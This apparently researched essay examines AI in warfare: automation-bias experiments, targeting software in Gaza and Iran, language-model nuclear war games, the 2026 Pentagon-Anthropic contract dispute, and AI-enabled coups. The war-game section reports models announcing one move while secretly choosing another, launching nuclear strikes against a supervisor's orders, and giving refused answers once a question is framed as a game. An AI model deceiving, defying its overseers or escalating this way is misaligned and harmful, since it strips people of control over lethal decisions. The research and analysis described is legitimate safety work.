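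Over-reliance on AI, or automation bias, is hard to prove in a secret operation, but researchers can measure it in experiments. It can lead people either to follow a machine's wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

Kahn and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment in May 2025, with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

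In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and civilians 9.0 percent. These figures understate the bias because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds with wrong advice alone, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

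The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and interprets this as distrust of algorithms. That figure is probably too high, because its denominator is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to include many rounds in which the person had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The difference between cadets and civilians suggests that training helps, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start. They identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The cadets were also tested in a classroom, so their results may not hold for an officer in the fifteenth hour of a shift.

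People also respond to a system's reputation. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Kahn and Horowitz's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) had found the same tendency in a larger experiment with 9,000 adults from the public. In these experiments, advice from a system described as well tested was just as likely to be wrong, although it is sensible to trust a well-tested system more. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors through misplaced trust in software that is consistently accurate than in software whose accuracy varies. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 percent could have had this effect, since an officer who has seen nine correct names in a row has less reason to check the tenth carefully.

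People rely on a machine much more when they can't check its advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed civilians eight pictures of places in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol, hear a robot's opinion, and decide whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's opinions were random.

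When the robot disagreed with the 135 participants in the first experiment, they reversed their answer 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. When it disagreed with the 423 participants in the second, they reversed their answer 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble real military targeting. The participants had no military training and were working from a fading memory, so the results are weak evidence of how often an officer would give way.

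The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft again and see that the advice was wrong, whereas the participants in the missile experiment had nothing left to look at. An officer who reviews an outdated file on a building, or confirms only that a target is male, is closer to the position of those participants. Training may do little for that officer, who needs a fresh photograph or a second source.

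Advice can also change moral judgements. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, 48 percent changed their answer. The robot and the human adviser had almost the same influence. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. They therefore had not been firmly convinced the first time, and whoever decides what the software recommends has considerable influence over the officers who use it.

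### Better data can also save civilians

Supporters of these systems argue that people also make terrible mistakes without them. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, who would have lived if the crew had trusted the ship's Aegis combat system. Kahn and colleagues note that the system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

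Software could prevent some strikes like the one on Minab. It could flag old target files, compare every file with recent satellite images, and send a file back if the images showed a playground or a new wall. US Central Command, which runs the war on Iran, has tightened its targeting procedures since the strike and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. This is a reasonable response if old files were the main cause. But officers might take the lack of a warning as proof that a target is safe to attack, which is the other form of automation bias. The West Point experiment did not test for this form.

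Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistaken strikes often begin with a false assumption that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures will make these errors faster. He added that armies rarely ask for features that protect civilians, "so they don't get them". AI's potential to save lives therefore depends on what armies order and whether they investigate their mistakes.

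More accurate targeting software may not reduce deaths if an army uses the time the software saves to attack more targets.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets attacked per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of attacks that hit the wrong target | 10% | 3% |
| Wrong targets per day | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong targets in a war of 10,000 attacks | 1,000 | 300 |

The software makes each attack less likely to hit the wrong target, but triples the number of wrong targets hit each day. Whether it saves lives overall depends on the total number of attacks in the war (last row). If the army carries out 10,000 attacks either way, the software reduces the number of mistakes from 1,000 to 300. If the software lets the army carry out 100,000 attacks, the number rises to 3,000.

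By July 2026, Central Command's chief had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with victory. If so, faster targeting didn't shorten the war, and a shorter war was the most likely way for a higher rate of attack to save lives.

### Which deaths to attribute to AI

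The people who approved these strikes were responsible for them, but AI may still have been a cause, as it is when software steers a Ukrainian drone to the soldier its pilot picked. The comparison with other routes to mass death depends on how many people would have lived if the software had not existed.

AI's contribution is clearer in Gaza than in Iran. According to the +972 report, the Israeli military had previously reserved attacks on named people in their homes for senior commanders, partly because confirming each target took a lot of work. Analysts could not have investigated tens of thousands of low-ranking members in six weeks. Without Lavender, many of the strikes on them would probably not have happened in that form. If the software led to even 200 additional strikes, with an average of five deaths each, those strikes would account for a thousand deaths.

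But Israel might have killed as many people by other means. After October 7, its leaders were determined to destroy Hamas and accepted high civilian casualties. An air force with no list of names can bomb whole districts, as many did in the twentieth century. So Lavender may mostly have changed which people died.

No reliable total exists for deaths due to AI. Lavender's error rate implies about 3,700 wrongly marked people on a list of 37,000, but nobody has published how many of them the military attacked, or how many bystanders died with them. A broader count would include everyone who died in a strike on a target that software proposed. Gaza's health ministry has recorded more than 70,000 deaths in the war, but its count doesn't show how the military chose each target. Probably more than a thousand people died who would have lived without AI, but the number could be anywhere from hundreds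 to tens of thousands.

The pace of the strikes in Iran is weaker evidence of AI's effect than it seems, because American-led air forces carried out roughly 40,000 strikes in the six weeks of the 1991 Gulf War without any software like Maven. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since several strikes can hit one target, but a rich country can clearly bomb at this rate if it assigns enough people to the planning. Maven may mainly have let a much smaller staff do that planning. The United States could have used the time saved to check targets more carefully, and the attack on the school suggests that it did not check them carefully enough.

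AI may have contributed little to the Minab deaths. Buildings stay in place, so if an old file listed the school as a military site, it could have been on a target list for years. A slower campaign would have given analysts more time to notice the mistake, but analysts also missed a targeting error in Belgrade. The Pentagon's findings could show whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building before the strike, and what Maven displayed to the officer who approved the strike.

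## War games with language models, and the nuclear route

In Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, AI's share of the death toll depends on thousands of separate strikes. A single decision to use nuclear weapons could kill more people than all of those strikes combined. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, so AI could contribute to mass death just by making a nuclear attack more likely.

### What a small increase in risk would mean

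Maas and colleagues collect projected death tolls from old American war plans. A 1955 plan would have killed about 60 million people in the Soviet Union, and a 1962 plan would have killed 285 million in the Soviet and Chinese bloc. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths, including deaths from fallout in neutral and allied countries. The American and Russian arsenals have shrunk a great deal since then, but each country still has thousands of warheads.

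Famine could kill more people than the explosions. Maas and colleagues cite research on a war in which about 100 bombs hit cities and industrial areas. Smoke would block sunlight and cut maize and wheat production in the United States and China by 20 to 40 percent for five years, putting as many as two billion people at risk of starvation. Some scientists dispute the climate models behind these estimates.

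Because a nuclear war could kill so many people, even a small change in its probability matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the war would kill 100 million people, and AI raises the chance to 1.1 percent. AI then adds 100,000 expected deaths a year. At Ukraine's rate of about twenty drones per death, an army would need two million drones a year to kill as many people. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of nuclear war well enough to detect a change that small. AI might also lower the risk, for example by catching false alarms.

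### Six ways AI could lead to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues, who doubted that armies could get enough drones for a global catastrophe, described six ways AI could contribute to nuclear war.

| Role of AI | How it could lead to nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Automated decisions | A state lets software authorise a launch or choose targets after a launch order. A false alarm could then start a war that nobody intended. |
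| Pressure on leaders | AI speeds up a conflict, or leaders merely believe that the enemy's AI is faster than their own. They decide in a hurry and misjudge the situation. |
| Supporting systems | AI runs something that nuclear forces rely on, such as a power grid or an intelligence database, and a fault there spreads. |
| False information | AI-made disinformation misleads leaders in a crisis. A third party could use it to provoke a war between two others. |
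| Cyberattacks | Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command and control. A state might also mistake an attack on its conventional forces for one on its nuclear forces. |
| A weaker deterrent | AI helps a state track the submarines that carry an enemy's missiles. Either side may then see an advantage in striking first. |

Few governments seem to want automated launch decisions. The nearest precedent is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. Officers could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, it could launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with only a few people involved. Some American commentators want a similar system with AI, but Maas and colleagues report that senior US defence officials have ruled it out.

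A government might still find such a system tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would order a strike that invites retaliation, but would have less reason for doubt if a machine would launch the strike regardless.

The other five dangers don't require a government to give up the launch decision, and some of the conditions for them already exist. In February 2026 more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. AI is already part of some nuclear command systems, according to the resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The participants thought AI posed fairly little risk in weapons research but could pose extreme risks when it helps leaders make decisions. The Nuclear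 Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that safeguards have not kept up.

### Early experiments with simulated crises

Language models such as ChatGPT could summarise intelligence for leaders or suggest options in a crisis. Researchers have had the models play war games to test what they would recommend.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 turns. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. On each turn the model chose from a list of actions that ran from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers gave each action a severity score, from −2 for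 de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and tracked each nation's total.

All five models escalated early in the game, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were still more common than aggressive ones. Most of the models took some violent or nuclear actions, but these were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. No company would sell that version as an adviser, so its results are weak evidence about the models that governments might use.

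Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their decisions. The models also failed to imitate differences between people, behaving much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether a model would use nuclear weapons sooner than an expert would.

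### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six times, and each model also played once against itself. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

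At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out war was much rarer.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a threat of strategic strikes, or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
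| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in about one game in six and lost every game against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won most of its games. Payne concludes that a model can seem safe in one setting and become dangerous in another. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

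The 14 percent for GPT-5.2 is misleadingly high because both of its all-out wars were caused by a rule of the game, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a larger campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

Eight of the 30 actions available to the models were concessions, but no model chose any of them in 329 turns. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

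The rules of the game probably explain much of this. On each turn, the player who took the more extreme action gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two actions. A player who lost enough territory lost the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory, while a tactical nuclear strike could gain it but would damage the player's forces. Some scenarios also included a warning to the leader that an opportunity might not come again. Payne answers a related criticism, that his Cold War setting had primed the models, by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently in it. Their differences show that the setting didn't determine every move, but we don't know how often the models would have used nuclear weapons if the rules had rewarded restraint.

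### The same model, with very different results

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend a course of action in 151 written scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers.

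Part of the gap between Payne's 95 percent and these figures arises because Payne counted games, each of which involved many decisions. If two models each make 20 decisions, and each decision has an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. A model that looks cautious in a single answer could therefore be a dangerous adviser in a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and from how each side reacted to the other.

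An earlier experiment by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), also seems to show that the same kind of model can be cautious or reckless depending on how the researcher designs the test. Models could negotiate, match an opponent's move or escalate in several geopolitical scenarios, and they escalated only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne suggested that the language of diplomacy had made them more careful.

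Smaller changes also affect the models' answers. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not others. The models recommended one of these in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, but in only 10 percent when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real policy differences between the two countries. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and suggested a nuclear strike had less effect. They raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and about 4 points for two others, but made no significant difference for the other five.

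The language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two invented countries has nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government would not want an adviser whose recommendation depended on language. However, the experiment doesn't show how willing the models are to start a nuclear war, because the game was designed so that launching always wins.

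Telling a model not to launch may not prevent a launch either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and in which better reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

### How much the games say about a real crisis

A language model in a war game may be playing a role. Its training data include novels, films and Cold War strategy books, and a story about a nuclear standoff lends itself to a dramatic ending. The Japanese-language experiment gives some evidence for this. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game.

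This makes the games a poor guide to what a model would do if it treated the crisis as real. But that is only partly reassuring, because military staffs run exercises all the time, and a planner who calls a question an exercise may get a recommendation the model would otherwise have refused to give.

The lack of real stakes in a war game matters less for language models than for human players, because a model has no family or city to lose even in a real war. A person who launches a nuclear strike in a game knows that nobody will die, and might act very differently in a real war. The objection is therefore strongest against comparisons between people and models, because the human results are unreliable.

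The most important limit is that no government is known to plan to let a language model order a launch. Payne writes that nobody proposes it, and Jensen and colleagues say they don't support it. Both argue that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach a leader. Jensen and colleagues defend their multiple-choice questions by pointing out that military planners often give a leader several courses of action to compare. They also tested the format by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 19 percent of their answers on escalation, so the fixed list excluded some of what the models would have recommended.

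That reply is reasonable, but neither study tested its most important step: whether a leader would follow the model's advice. Automation bias makes this more likely, but a president would also hear from generals and diplomats, and a recommendation to use nuclear weapons would meet more resistance than one to bomb a building. The models Payne tested are also out of date, as he expected they soon would be. The experiments are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis is unstable, but only weak evidence about how likely nuclear war is.

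### Escalation at machine speed

AI could also push two states towards war without advising anyone. Suppose Red and Blue patrol the same strait with autonomous drones. Blue's software is allowed to fire at any aircraft that comes within two kilometres of a Blue ship. Wind blows a Red drone across that line, and Blue's software shoots it down. Red's software classifies the loss as an attack and strikes the ship. Blue's missiles then hit the base that launched the drones. All this could take a few minutes, and each program would have followed a rule that its designers considered defensive.

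No software in this example controls a nuclear weapon. But some countries, including China, use the same kinds of missile for nuclear and conventional warheads. If Red keeps such missiles at the base, its leaders may hear of a Blue attack on their nuclear forces before they hear about the drone.

Writers on this danger often compare it to the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, which nobody intended. An investment fund used a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another, more than 27,000 in 14 seconds, while ordinary buyers left the market. The Dow Jones index fell by roughly 600 points in five minutes. The futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes.

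The comparison shows how programs that each follow a sensible rule can together cause a disaster. War would be worse in some ways. The exchange that the traders shared could stop them all at once, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. Two enemies have no shared authority that can stop them both, and nobody can undo a missile strike. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn from small failures, while Red's and Blue's software might interact for the first time in a real crisis.

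In other ways, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Traders had authorised their programs to buy and sell, but governments have not authorised software to launch nuclear weapons. Ships and aircraft also move much more slowly than electronic orders, which gives leaders some time to intervene. The 2010 crash is therefore a better model for a sudden clash between drones than for an accidental nuclear war. Such a clash could still put leaders under great pressure. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that today's AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

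### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. Relations with Washington were very bad because, less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

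Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had found nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had in fact triggered the satellite alert.

Petrov probably gets too much credit in popular accounts, which often say he prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the warning or rejected it themselves. But if he had passed it on as genuine, Soviet leaders would have had even less time to judge whether it was real, at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War.

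A pause helped because Petrov could check the warning against radar. AI could help with such checks if it compared satellite and radar data independently. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that American early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could improve how they process and verify information. A modern program might have detected, as Petrov did, that the radar showed nothing, or it might have combined all the data into a single confident estimate that hid the disagreement.

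At the Washington meeting in February 2026, one speaker argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis because they give diplomats time to talk to the other side. Armies usually buy AI to make decisions faster. A government could instead use the time that AI saves on analysis to give its leaders longer to think, but an enemy with faster weapons may force them to decide quickly.

### Promises to keep people in control

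On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had made this commitment together. The statement was not a treaty and included no inspections.

An American law followed in December 2024 as part of the annual defence act. It established a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The law is a statement of policy with no penalties, and it permits AI in early warning and planning. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would be stricter, barring AI from launch decisions.

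Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. They are the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Britain and France made their promise jointly with the United States in 2022. The other two nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having nuclear weapons. Under a 2022 North Korean law, the country will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. This could mean either that officers have standing orders to fire or that software would make the decision.

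The promise between the United States and China probably still holds, because neither government has withdrawn it. Their presidents also made a broader promise in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike is a major military action, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. As Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

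Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin during the same trip. According to Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no dates and made no arms control commitments. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A working crisis line may be more useful than a declaration if drones from the two countries clash by accident.

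Nobody outside a government can check that it keeps these promises, because that would require inspecting its most secret software. There is little reason to suspect that any of the seven is breaking them, since leaders have a strong interest in keeping the power to launch for themselves. But the promises cover only automated launch decisions, not AI that hunts for submarines, breaks into command networks or prepares the warning a president sees.

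## The Anthropic dispute and armies that need no soldiers

Seven governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches, but such a promise leaves open which people would have control and whether they could refuse an order. In 2026, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude raised the same two questions about military AI in general.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

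American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

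In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

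Amodei refused on February 26. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but he considered today's AI too unreliable to run them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research. He also pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security.

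On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and said "we are very close here".

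### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in San Francisco and Washington, because cases under the two laws go to different courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on almost every claim. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

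On September 25 the appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause operations to fail.

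| | San Francisco, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who sabotages or subverts a system | "Any person" who manipulates a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
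| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it a hearing first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation |

The legal conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The courts still disagree about the government's motive, although they considered much the same facts.

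Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington. She argued that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage" and should cover only deceptive acts, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The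 D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split decision makes this one more plausible.

### Who should decide what military AI may do

Neither ruling settles this question, because both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy from another company. The courts had to decide whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk.

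The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint answer to voters for how the country fights, and a company doesn't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have had to wait for a company's permission, which no army could accept. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

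Anthropic argues that it knows best how Claude fails and shouldn't sell Claude for a task it can't do safely. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. A manufacturer that refuses to certify an aircraft engine for a certain use is in a similar position, and few people would say that it was vetoing the air force's decisions.

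The government has the better argument about who should have the final say, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit because no American statute bans autonomous weapons. Limits written by Congress would bind every supplier, and voters could remove the people who wrote them.

The dispute probably had little immediate effect on weapons. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. The drones that pick targets in Ukraine use small image-recognition programs and don't need a model like Claude. Anthropic's limit was also purely contractual, since the company couldn't see what military users asked Claude to do. A supplier's refusal, like a soldier's, achieves little if someone else will do the job, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced its own agreement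 with the Pentagon as the talks collapsed.

### Why mass killing has depended on obedience

Governments have killed more people than any terrorist group. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that they killed about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in combat. Many historians consider his total too high, especially for the Soviet Union. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) estimates that 60 million to 150 million people died in mass killings in the twentieth century. Both totals include people whom governments starved or worked to death. A small state can pass the threshold of a million deaths. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of 1.5 to 2 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people in less than four years.

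All of these rulers needed other people to draw up lists, make arrests, drive trucks, guard camps and shoot, and any of those people could refuse, warn the victims or work slowly.

Officers' refusal to attack helped defeat the coup in Moscow in August 1991. Communist hardliners detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, held out in the parliament building with tens of thousands of supporters around it. The plotters planned to have Alpha Group, a KGB special forces unit, storm the building. The unit's officers inspected the site, concluded that an assault would cause a bloodbath, and declined to attack. The coup collapsed the next day, after three civilians had died in clashes with troops. Accounts differ on whether anyone gave the final order, but the plotters clearly couldn't rely on their own forces.

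Two years earlier in Beijing, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the Chinese leadership replaced and imprisoned him. Other officers carried out the operation, in which soldiers killed hundreds of people and possibly thousands.

Automation could make an attack on civilians easier to carry out by reducing the number of people who must cooperate. If an attack needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If two people can launch the same attack with autonomous drones, the chance that both obey is 81 percent. Real commanders influence one another, and a ruler can replace those who refuse, as happened in Beijing. But each replacement takes time and may alert others, and a ruler who needs only two people can choose them for their loyalty.

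### Amodei's drone army

Amodei developed this argument in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, the same essay in which he ranked biology as his greatest worry. He imagined a swarm of AI-directed drones that could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen. He worries most about autocracies, above all China, but he also considers democracies a risk. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, but he fears that a government could get around these if the weapons needed very few operators.

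He still wants democracies to arm themselves with such weapons against autocracies, but with limits and closer oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. The District Court quotes the essay's call for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies".

The two uses that Anthropic prohibited would give a ruler most of what he would need in this scenario. Surveillance would identify opponents, as Israel's targeting software identified suspected fighters, and autonomous weapons could attack those opponents without soldiers. But in his February statement Amodei defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that AI was not reliable enough. More testing and better models could overcome that objection, but they would also make obedient weapons more dangerous, because a ruler could depend on them more.

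Amodei's swarm is far larger than current production could supply. At Ukraine's 2026 rate of about 8.5 million FPV drones a year, building a billion would take almost 120 years. But a ruler could terrorise one country with far fewer.

### How a small group could seize power

People who don't already control a state might also want obedient machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. They are considering AI that is better than the top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They identify three dangers.

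| Danger | How it could lead to a coup | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is loyal to one leader | A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI that follows only the leader's orders | AI that obeys the law and refuses to assist a coup. No one person directs enough military AI to stage one, and the armed forces buy from several suppliers |
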